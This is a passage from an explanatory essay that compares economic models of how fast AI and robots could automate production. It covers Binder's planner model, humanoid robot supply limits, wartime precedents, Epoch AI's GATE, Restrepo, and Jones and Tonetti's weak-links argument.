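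The 30% row, which Binder calls conservative, still assumes a higher saving rate than the United States has now. At 20%, close to the present rate, the first doubling takes just under six years with no lag. If a one-year lag adds about three years, as it does at 30%, the first doubling takes nearly nine years, compared with seven in Binder's cautious case.

Saving would probably rise, because returns on investment would be so high, but the planner with no limit on saving saves over 60% of output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth. No peacetime democracy has saved anything like that much. Such high rates would hardly be necessary, though. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

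Consumption could also rise, but only from the second year onwards, because several industries now sell their entire surplus to households and have nothing to spare for growth. In the fastest case Binder reports for rising consumption, electricity doubles in 3.2 years without construction lags, compared with 2.4 years when consumption stays flat.

### Why converting old capital saves only months

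The United States starts with about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Much of this is in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing industrial economy would need far less of. To test whether salvaging these assets could speed up the transition, Binder lets the planner demolish any of them and recover a fraction of the parts. Even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large fraction, electricity doubles only a few months sooner.

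Most of the stock is in use, and the planner can't scrap a hospital or a block of flats without lowering living standards. Most of what looks surplus would be little use for building industrial equipment, since a house contains few parts that would help build a turbine. Asking households to put off buying cars and appliances would also save almost nothing, because durable goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

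The calculation counts the materials in an old factory but leaves out the time saved by converting it, which is often the main benefit. Denain and Rivière estimate that a US car plant can retool for a new product in 6 to 10 months, while a new plant takes more than two years. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. In the United States, where lags are long, reusing industrial buildings could save more than Binder's result suggests. Few of those buildings are power stations, so the saving would mostly help the robot and machinery industries, which are already the fastest to expand.

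### How quickly robots could multiply

At emergency utilisation, the number of robots in Binder's model rises from near zero to more than 20 million by about the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. He checks this against work by Denain and Rivière, who looked at the factories and parts that robot makers would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* cites their figure of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 and calls the two paths broadly comparable.

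Denain and Rivière are more cautious than that summary suggests. They estimate how many humanoid robots the world could be making three years later if demand soared at the end of 2027. They call 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible, but say more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well.

The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them went to humanoids. Supporting 5 to 15 million robots would require production to rise 10- to 30-fold. Robots with very dexterous hands could each need at least three times as many reducers.

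Denain and Rivière forecast annual output, while Binder forecasts the total number of robots, so comparing them requires an assumption about how production grows. Suppose production starts at 200,000 a year when demand soars, grows steadily for three years to the levels Denain and Rivière describe, and doubles in the fourth. Their plausible range then implies 12 to 22 million robots by the end of the fourth year, and their clearly achievable range implies 4 to 7 million. Binder's 20 million is near the top of the plausible range, and it covers only the United States, with no extra imports, whereas Denain and Rivière count the whole world's output.

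However, they assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and they exclude robots that build other robots. Their estimate is therefore closer to a forecast of the first few years than to a limit on how fast a fully automated economy could grow.

Carmakers produce about 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* If half that capacity went into 80-kilogram robots, it would yield about 840 million robots a year, more than a thousand times what today's reducer supply allows. Total industrial capacity is therefore a poor guide to the early years, when a shortage of one small part can limit production.

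### How many humanoids factories make now

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry committee's count was much higher, at more than 40,000 for China, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

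The lower counts fit better with what the largest makers report. Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). AgiBot had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint estimates that the two shipped roughly 17,000 in the first half of the year. If the world total were above 40,000, much smaller rivals would have shipped more than the two leaders combined, unless the committee used a wider definition of a humanoid.

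Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 robot shipments in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000. Reaching 5 to 15 million a year would take an 80- to 300-fold increase. If output kept tripling every year, as it roughly did from 2025 to 2026, it would reach about 4 million in 2030. Smart Analytics Global expects only half a million by then, but its forecast doesn't cover the case where robots can suddenly do most manual work.

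Robot makers' own production targets have been unreliable. Tesla planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. All manufacturers outside China shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global, although that figure may leave out robots that Tesla keeps for its own factories. Binder also assumes that a finished robot costs $30,000 in mass production, while McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts alone for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000.

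Low robot production today is weak evidence against a fast expansion, because current robots can do little useful work and few customers have a reason to buy them. But a slow start would still cause a delay of about 1.5 to 2.3 years if there were 4 to 7 million robots in the fourth year, instead of the 20 million on Binder's path, and the number doubled every year.

The whole economy might fall behind by less. A robot that works three shifts works as many hours as three people, so 4 million robots would equal 12 million workers. Binder also expects factories to employ more people during the early boom, when high prices would make it worth running idle plants.

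### How fast real economies have changed

Wars provide the best evidence on how quickly industry can change what it makes. Denain and Rivière compare how much output multiplied each year before and after a sudden jump in demand. The last column gives the doubling times implied by their figures.

| | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
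| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

A sixteenfold expansion of machinery would take 2.7 years at the pace of US fighter production and a little over four years at the pace of Soviet tank production. Binder's claim that an economy could change its mix of industries within a few years therefore has precedents.

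These comparisons are imperfect because tank factories drew on existing steel mills and machine tools, whereas an automated economy would have to expand those too. Synthetic rubber is a closer match because the industry had to start almost from nothing, and it took four years with enormous government funding.

US electricity generation grew much more slowly during the same war, from about 180 terawatt-hours in 1940 to about 280 in 1944, or about 12% a year. American industry changed its products far faster than it expanded its power supply, and Binder's model produces the same pattern. However, the government wasn't trying to double electricity generation, and the idle plants and millions of unemployed people at the start of the war made expansion easier.

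China is a longer, peacetime example. By official figures, its annual electricity generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, from about 1,360 terawatt-hours to 4,200, doubling about every six years. Steel output grew about fivefold. China invested around two fifths of its output for much of the decade and could move workers from farms into factories.

A first doubling in four to five years would be only moderately faster than China managed with human labour. The second, in a little over two years, would be more than twice as fast as China's, and no large economy has come close to that. The precedents therefore make Binder's first few years believable, but they provide little evidence about the later acceleration, which depends on full automation removing the limit that the need for workers placed on growth in both countries.

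### What the planner's optimum leaves out

The planner knows every industry's future needs and starts building copper smelters before any customer has ordered copper. Real firms usually wait for orders or high prices, and some build too much of the wrong thing. Binder acknowledges that investors might be slow to start redirecting their money, and that early automated construction might be slow while builders learn how to do it. He also notes that the economy will probably already be partly automated by the time AI can do nearly all work, which would shorten the transition. He hasn't modelled either effect, so it is unclear which is larger.

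Dividing the economy into 71 industries also hides shortages within each one. The model treats a dollar of any machinery as equally useful wherever machinery is needed, but a robot maker short of planetary reducers can't use lawnmower gearboxes instead. Such shortages would be temporary, since firms could build reducer factories, but each would add a construction delay. Power equipment is already scarce, and electricity is the industry that limits the speed of the transition.

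Household consumption also wouldn't automatically stay fixed in a market economy. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Households would then buy fewer of them, which would free resources for building. But a government might tax or restrict the boom if voters could no longer afford a new car or a house repair.

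The transition also depends on investors' beliefs. Caballero (2026) models an economy in which AI capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot, which eventually lowers interest rates and makes a much larger capital stock sustainable. If investors in the model price everything correctly, the economy never reaches this high-capital state from a low starting point, because interest rates rise during the build-out. It gets there only if excessive optimism keeps investment going long enough, so the transition fails if investors correct their beliefs too early.

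That is a serious possibility for AI that raises productivity without replacing most workers, but it seems less likely under full automation. In Caballero's high-capital economy, wages are higher than before, so people still do valuable work. Binder's factories, by contrast, could pay for themselves in a couple of years without any workers. Investors wouldn't need to be over-optimistic to keep building at returns that high, but they would need to expect governments to let them keep the profits.

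## The case for one to two decades, set by investment in compute

Binder's calculations start with AI that can already do everything, and at his central prices the cost of computing hardly slows growth. Other economists and AI researchers start with today's AI, which can do only some tasks, and assume that each further task requires more compute. In their models, automation spreads as fast as society can build chips and improve algorithms. The models track effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

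### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025) sets out the most detailed model of this kind, Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In it, an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, AI hardware, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The planner also divides the available compute between training larger AI models and running existing ones. Larger models can do more tasks, and running them supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. This raises output, which leaves the planner more to invest in the next round.

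Effective compute, C, changes according to

dC/dt = sC − 0.3C + IHS

I is the value of the new hardware, H is the computing power a dollar buys, S is the efficiency of the algorithms, and s is the growth rate of S. The 0.3 is the share of hardware that fails or becomes obsolete each year. Better algorithms raise the value of every installed chip, while better chip designs help only with new purchases.

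Research drives both kinds of progress. For algorithms, the growth rate is

s = θ · S^(−0.32) · R^0.14

where R is yearly research spending and θ is a constant. A tenfold larger budget speeds up progress by only 38%, and every tenfold improvement in the algorithms halves the speed of further progress. Algorithmic efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year and slows further as it approaches a ceiling, by default a 10,000-fold improvement. Chips follow a similar equation, starting at 27.5% a year.

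Expanding quickly costs extra. If x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, then the price per unit, relative to the price under very slow expansion, is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

The 2 is in years and is based on how long a chip factory takes to build. The exponent of 4 makes the price rise steeply. The price of ordinary capital rises much less steeply, following 1 + x/2.

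| Capacity added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Relative price of compute | Relative price of other capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

Since 30% of AI hardware drops out each year, the stock grows by 70% only if the planner adds 100%, at ten times the basic price. (The paper's own illustration, in which these costs consume about 70% of the spending, seems to have the share backwards. With the values it uses, the formula gives 27%.)

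### From compute to tasks

By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and a model needs 10^36.5 effective operations of training to do all of them. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. Between 10^30.6 and 10^36.5 effective operations, each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do about another 15% of all tasks.

Letting a model think for longer can replace some of its training. On the default settings, up to 100,000 times more compute when the model is used substitutes for about 300 times more training, which lowers the training needed for the last tasks to about 10^34 operations. New automation would then begin when a training run is about 230 times the size of the largest run of early 2025. AI could do half of all tasks at 100,000 times that size, and all tasks at 200 million times.

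In the model, a shortage of any one task holds back the rest, though not severely. Suppose digital workers are unlimited wherever AI can do the job, displaced people move freely to the remaining tasks, and the stock of buildings and machinery stays fixed. Output is then 3.1 times its level without automation when AI does half the tasks, and 45 times when it does nine tenths. If displaced people can't change jobs, the multiples drop to 2 and 10.

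The paper's tables and text give different values for several defaults. For example, the cap on algorithmic gains is 10,000-fold in the tables and 100,000-fold in the text. The figures here use the tables except for algorithm research, where the default is outside the range the tables permit.

### Where two decades comes from

The announcement accompanying the paper, also called *GATE* (2025), reports that even with conservative settings, such as modest returns to research, the model produces enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, world output grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out.

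A rough calculation with the default equations shows how compute could grow so much. Suppose the world spends 50 times as much on AI hardware, and both research budgets rise tenfold at the start.

| Source of extra training compute | Multiple after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Using all the world's AI chips for a single training run | 200 |
| More spending on hardware | 50 |
| Better algorithms | about 140 |
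| Better chips | about 120 |

Multiplying these gives about 170 million, just short of the 200 million needed for every task. The calculation leaves out the penalty for rapid expansion and the extra money that a growing economy could invest. These omissions bias the result in opposite directions, so it is only a check on the order of magnitude.

The multiple of 200 in the first row is a weak point. The paper puts usable AI compute at about 10^28 operations a year and assumes a planner can direct all of it into one training run on the first day. Real laboratories compete, and each trains its own models, so the compute is divided among them. The assumption probably explains much of the dramatic growth in the model's first few years, because a multiple of 200 is almost enough on its own to reach the level where new automation begins.

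### The forecast of 23% growth in 2027

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the online version for a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and report that the default settings gave world growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's announcement gives no figure for that year, but 23% is within its range, which works out to 6% to 60% a year.

Growth of 23% would be nearly eight times the recent average. Both economists put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell assumes AI could take over about a quarter of work without new physical equipment, and argues that it would have to take over all of that quarter within two years to produce such growth. The scenario also assumes the world spends 20% of its output on AI from the start, which did not happen. Epoch AI calls that spending unrealistic.

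Changing other settings made little difference. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the surge moved back by only a year. Benzell chose the most pessimistic values the tool allows and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objects that a planning tool should at least permit a future in which growth doesn't take off.

Epoch AI says in its guide to the online version that the outputs are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying the general pattern of automation and calls the numbers much less reliable. That caution is fair, and it also applies to the two-decade result. The model assumes that enough compute eventually automates any task, so it takes full automation as given and estimates only when it happens.

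### What economists object to

Benzell and Fradkin most sharply criticize the link between compute and automation, because nobody has measured it. They also doubt that one number can describe how easily the economy substitutes between every pair of tasks. Some tasks, such as trimming hedges and driving buses, have little to do with each other, while others are useless unless done together. A few essential tasks could limit output even if most are easy to replace, which is the main argument for a much slower transition.

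They also dislike the planner, because automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do, and governments could change the saving rate by running deficits. Benzell would rather let users choose the saving rate. He also thinks competing laboratories would duplicate one another's training, though he notes that dividing training compute by five might delay automation by only about a year. If compute grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, the average needed for a 200-million-fold increase in twenty years, the delay would be 1.7 years.

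Some of the omissions make GATE's estimates too conservative. AI in the model does work but never invents a better turbine or a cheaper way to build houses, so technology outside computing doesn't improve. Fradkin gives the example of AI cutting a warehouse's heating and cooling costs, a gain the model can't include.

Other omissions make *GATE* too fast. It leaves out electricity supply and shortages of training data. The paper also cites research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 physical operations. Automating the last tasks would take a run of at least 10^30 physical operations, even if algorithms reached the full 10,000-fold gain. The model also leaves out robots and assumes that software can replace a bricklayer as easily as a bookkeeper.

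### What the two decades measure

GATE's two decades start in 2025, well before AI can do nearly all productive tasks. They therefore include the time before capable AI arrives as well as the time spent building, and the transition itself takes up only the last part.

The model's defaults give a rough estimate of how long that part would last. When training reaches 10^34 operations, AI can do the hardest tasks only by thinking at enormous length. One digital worker would then need about $6 million of hardware, even with the better chips and algorithms in the table above, and few employers would pay that. Another tenfold increase in training would lower the cost to about $60,000, because in the model each tenfold increase cuts running costs a hundredfold. That increase would take about 2.4 years if training grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. AI would already be doing most of the easier work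 by then.

In GATE, the transition is short because society builds most of the chips while AI is still learning the harder tasks. If capable algorithms arrived before the chips needed to run them at scale, more of those chips would still have to be built.

### Why people keep working while compute is scarce

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, studies an economy in which AI can in principle do everything but compute is limited. In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, the amount of each kind of work, X, is

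X = L + Q/α

L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. Physical jobs fit the same equation if Q also includes energy and computer-controlled machines. Progress can come from better algorithms, which lower α, or from more compute.

Compute goes wherever it adds most to output. An employer who wants to replace a nurse must take compute away from other uses, and will do so only if the compute is worth less there than the nurse's pay. Restrepo's July 2025 draft, *We Wont be Missed*, writes the condition for leaving a job to people as

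Aα > wage

where A is what a unit of compute earns elsewhere. Having an AI that can do the job is therefore not enough to replace the person.

Suppose an economy has 100 people and two jobs, bookkeeping and nursing, and anyone can do either. Replacing a bookkeeper takes 1 unit of compute and replacing a nurse takes 100. Output is $100,000 times the square root of the product of the amounts of bookkeeping and nursing, so producing anything requires both. AI can do both jobs from the beginning.

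| Units of compute | Output | Pay per person | Nursing done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $50,000 | None |
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | None |
| 2,500 | $50 million | $250,000 | None |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $500,000 | None |
| 90,000 | $500 million | $500,000 | 80% |
| 1 million | $5.05 billion | $500,000 | 98% |

With 2,500 units of compute, everyone works as a nurse. Each unit earns $10,000 in bookkeeping and it takes 100 units to replace a nurse, so replacing one would mean giving up $1 million to save $250,000 in pay. As compute expands, bookkeeping becomes plentiful and an additional unit is worth less. At 10,000 units, it is worth $5,000, so the compute needed to replace a nurse costs $500,000, exactly what a nurse then earns. Beyond that point, AI does nursing too, and pay stops rising because no employer will pay a nurse more than the cost of the compute that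 would do the same work.

If compute doubled every year, going from 100 to 10,000 units would take 6.6 years. All of that delay would come from building the compute, since AI would have been able to do the nursing from the start.

Restrepo reaches the same results for a much wider class of economies. When compute is the constraint, AI first takes over the work within each skill that needs the least compute, and people gradually move to the rest. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on. He calls this bottleneck work and gives energy production and logistics as possible examples. People may keep some other jobs entirely, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, because the economy can grow without more of that work.

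Bottleneck work won't stay exclusively human, despite the familiar objection that people should keep whatever they are relatively best at, however capable AI becomes. In the example, a hundred nurses can't support an economy with unlimited bookkeeping, so expanding output eventually requires more nursing than people can supply. The nurses keep working, but their share of income falls from half at 10,000 units of compute to 1% at a million.

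Total wages still end up higher than before AI, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people must compete with data centres for land or energy, this is no longer guaranteed. Restrepo thinks any loss would be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

### Growth after that follows compute

Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, and if people have no other jobs to themselves, output becomes

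Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total compute, and H is the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce. H stays fixed while Q grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows 40% a year, output would grow 60% a year. Output grows explosively only if compute does.

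The formula can also be used to estimate how long the transition would take if the algorithms arrived before the compute. Compute supplies half of output when Q equals H. Restrepo cites an early 2023 estimate of 10^21 operations a second for the world's computers, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. To match 3.6 billion workers, compute would have to grow 36,000-fold to 3.6 million-fold, or 15 to 22 doublings.

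| How fast total compute grows | Time to match the workforce |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 1.6 years, as it did from 2007 to 2023 on the figures Restrepo cites | 24 to 35 years |
| Doubles every year | 15 to 22 years |
| Doubles every six months | 8 to 11 years |

A transition in one to two decades therefore requires compute to grow faster than it did over those sixteen years, which is plausible once each chip can do a worker's job. The starting figure is also more than three years old, and better algorithms could reduce the compute needed per worker. Restrepo doesn't give a date. He takes the growth of compute as given, so his model doesn't show what would speed it up.

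### How the spread of difficulty changes the answer

In both models, AI can do every important task with a finite amount of compute. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider the case where this is false. They break jobs down into very small tasks, rank the tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do exponentially harder tasks over time.

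AI will be able to do every task by a definite date if the ranking has a hardest task, but never if the ranking has a long tail of ever harder ones. Suppose compute grows tenfold every two years. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly over six tenfold increases in compute, AI can do half of them after 6 years and all of them after 12. If each tenfold increase instead lets AI do a tenth of the tasks still left, AI takes 13 years to reach half and 44 years to reach nine tenths.

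Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

- With an endless tail of difficult tasks, output and wages rise at about the pace of the past century.
- With a limit to difficulty, full automation arrives in 20 years in the baseline case.
- A lower limit brings it in five years, with growth around ten times faster than in the endless-tail case. Wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- A burst of automation followed by a long tail makes wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

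Korinek and Suh chose the 20 and 5 years to match a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so the figures aren't evidence about how long automation takes. They show that rapid growth in compute is compatible with both a short transition and one that never ends, because the outcome depends on tasks nobody has automated yet. They argue that the computation human tasks require should have a limit, since the brain's computing capacity is finite. But society could still choose to leave some tasks unautomated, if people insist on human judges or priests.

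Accumulating capital adds a further delay. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to capital accumulation, and scarce minerals or other fixed resources can eventually stop growth.

### What would have to be true

For compute to set the pace, replacing a worker must cost much more than Binder assumes. His server price works out at roughly $3,300 per worker replaced. At present chip prices, and after enough training to minimise running costs, GATE's defaults come to about $48,000 per worker averaged across all tasks and $1 million for the hardest tasks. If Binder's figure is closer to the truth, chips would take up little of the economy's investment, and construction and power would matter more. Even then, his faster estimate could be wrong if chip factories proved unusually hard to expand.

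The timeline also depends on progress in algorithms. Fradkin accepts that GATE's range of compute may be enough for full automation, but he doubts that having the compute guarantees finding the right methods. If the methods come late, full automation could be delayed even after enough chips are built. In that case, Restrepo expects AI to take over each job as soon as it can do it, and some workers' pay to drop suddenly. If compute were the limit instead, pay would change smoothly, and employers would keep people in jobs that AI could already do because running the AI would cost too much.

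A transition of one to two decades is reasonable if the slower forecasts are wrong about the hardest tasks and foreseeable compute is enough to automate them, and if robots and electricity expand alongside the chips. GATE simply assumes all of this. If only people could do a long tail of essential tasks, the transition would take well over twenty years, however quickly the world built data centres.

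## The case for many decades or longer

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived in that time without changing the trend. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), yet growth has not sped up. Forecasters who expect the transition to take many decades think AI will fit this pattern, either because some tasks will be hard to automate or because firms, builders and governments will be slow to act.

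### Output limited by the slowest tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, develop the argument about hard tasks most fully. In their model, production consists of a fixed set of essential tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Output is

Y = Z · (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, αᵢ is the task's importance, and Z represents improvements that help every task equally. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes substitution very difficult. They call the scarce tasks "weak links".

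Suppose a firm has two equally important tasks, design and assembly. It does 100 units of each and produces 100 units of output. If AI raises design to 1,000 units while assembly stays the same, output rises to 134. Even unlimited design would raise output only to 135.

A similar formula applies to the whole economy. If tasks that make up a share s of costs became free and unlimited, and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would add less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer is about a third of output, so an unlimited supply of it would add 19%.

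The history of computing supports a low σ. Transistors per chip have increased about 50 million-fold since the 1970s, but the share of US business income paid for information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

In this model, most growth comes from giving machines more tasks, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Without that increase, at least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened. Better machines also help researchers find new ideas, which improve the machines further. This makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because people still do some essential tasks and, by assumption, get only 0.5% better at them each year.

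Jones's May 2026 slides contain newer projections than the paper's March draft. If automation by AI follows past patterns, growth takes about half a century to rise from 2% to 3% a year, and incomes around 2060 are only about 15% above the old trend. In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.7%, reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, and explodes before about 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

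In the March draft, growth eventually rises towards 19% a year even in the slow scenario, but so gradually that the effect is barely visible this century.

These projections rest on shaky measurements. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's estimates imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

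The model also fixes investment at 20% of output. With $2.50 of capital per dollar of output and 5% of capital wearing out each year, the capital stock grows by only 3% a year. Investing 60% of output would raise that to 19%. Binder's short transition depends on owners reinvesting much more once machines can replace workers, which the model's fixed investment share rules out.

Most of the slow decades in these projections would pass before AI can do nearly all tasks, and so before the transition begins. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones to this point. The author expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, which is sound even though his date for robots is optimistic.

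Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some jobs for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring would matter much to an economy of mines, factories and power plants, and builders could design new plants to avoid it.

### When a few tasks still need people

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Binder argues that output can still grow twentyfold if one task in twenty needs people. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain in that case, because it assumes displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks.

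Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula that allows people to move to the tasks that still need them. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people and machines supply unlimited amounts of the rest, output grows by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)). The table applies both formulas, with σ at 0.3, to an economy whose tasks all start with equal resources. The middle column assumes the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, which gives Binder's number.

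| Tasks that still need people | Nobody changes jobs | People move, fixed proportions | People move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 72 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 720 times |

Binder's twentyfold figure is therefore conservative if people can retrain and relocate. It is too high if they can't, or if the remaining tasks take up far more than a twentieth of working hours. For example, if those tasks take up a fifth of working hours, moving everyone into them allows only a fivefold expansion under fixed proportions.

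A hundredfold expansion would also need more than twentyfold growth. Binder expects that engineers would have automated the last tasks by the time the economy ran out of workers. That is reasonable if the obstacle is technical, but engineers can't remove a legal requirement that a human do the work.

Binder's reply also assumes that machines already do the other nineteen tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, it would take 176 years to reduce those tasks to a twentieth of their present number. At the faster scenario's initial pace of 4%, it would take 75 years. The pace increases in both scenarios, so neither would take quite that long. Binder's argument removes a low ceiling on output, but it doesn't show how soon machines could do most of the work.

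### If automation itself takes decades

Erdil and Besiroglu call slow automation one of the more compelling reasons explosive growth might not happen. Some tasks may need far more compute or data than others, so AI might do most office work decades before it could do general physical work. Even a 10,000-fold rise in world output would average only 12% a year over 80 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation would take so long. The largest plausible gap they have seen suggested between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation is a 10-billion-fold increase in training compute. If effective training compute grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, as in the rough calculation for GATE, it would cross that gap in 24 years. Growth would have to be only 33% a year for the crossing to take 80 years. They think the transition would plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most.

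They also reply that the largest gains come last. If machines take over 1% of all tasks each year, people move to the remaining tasks, and σ is 0.3, output grows by less than 3% a year for the first half century. Growth reaches 15% in the ninetieth year and passes 30% in the ninety-sixth, when only 4% of tasks still need people. Slow early growth is therefore weak evidence about growth near full automation.

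Slow automation would mainly delay the start of the transition to AI-dominated production, which would begin only near the end of that century. It would lengthen the transition itself only if AI could do the hardest tasks but the cost took decades to fall, or if machines remained too scarce to supply the abundance the formula assumes.

### Forty years from power station to electric factory

Firms may also be slow to use machines that work. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects were large but gradual. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

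In slides on the same argument, Narayanan distinguishes four stages, which are the invention of a method, its use in products, early adoption by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. He cites estimates that 40% of US adults were using generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those estimates date from 2024 and probably understate present use, but widespread use by individuals does not mean that businesses have reorganised around AI.

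Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back the technology, because AI must learn many jobs by doing them. He gives self-driving cars as an example. Jones counts more than twenty years between the 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency, and today's limited robotaxi services.

Electrification is the best-documented precedent. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. By 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. The effect on productivity came later still. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation cites research that finds a single break in the US productivity trend over 130 years, around 1930.

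The delay came from the way factories worked. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. These early attempts brought little advantage, according to a discussion published by O'Reilly. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then spread machines across a single floor in the order of the work and run only the ones they needed. This layout usually required a new building, and many owners waited because their old ones still worked.

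AI could follow the same path in existing firms. An AI worker in an office designed for people may save as little as a large electric motor did when it was attached to a factory's old shafts. But Binder's automated economy consists mostly of new plants, and electric drive spread first in new plants. He also compares AI to the arrival of skilled workers, who can follow instructions and use the tools already there, rather than to a new kind of machine. That comparison works better for software than for a steelworks, where somebody must redesign the equipment.

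*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The criticism is fair because earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, could not plan the factories that used them.

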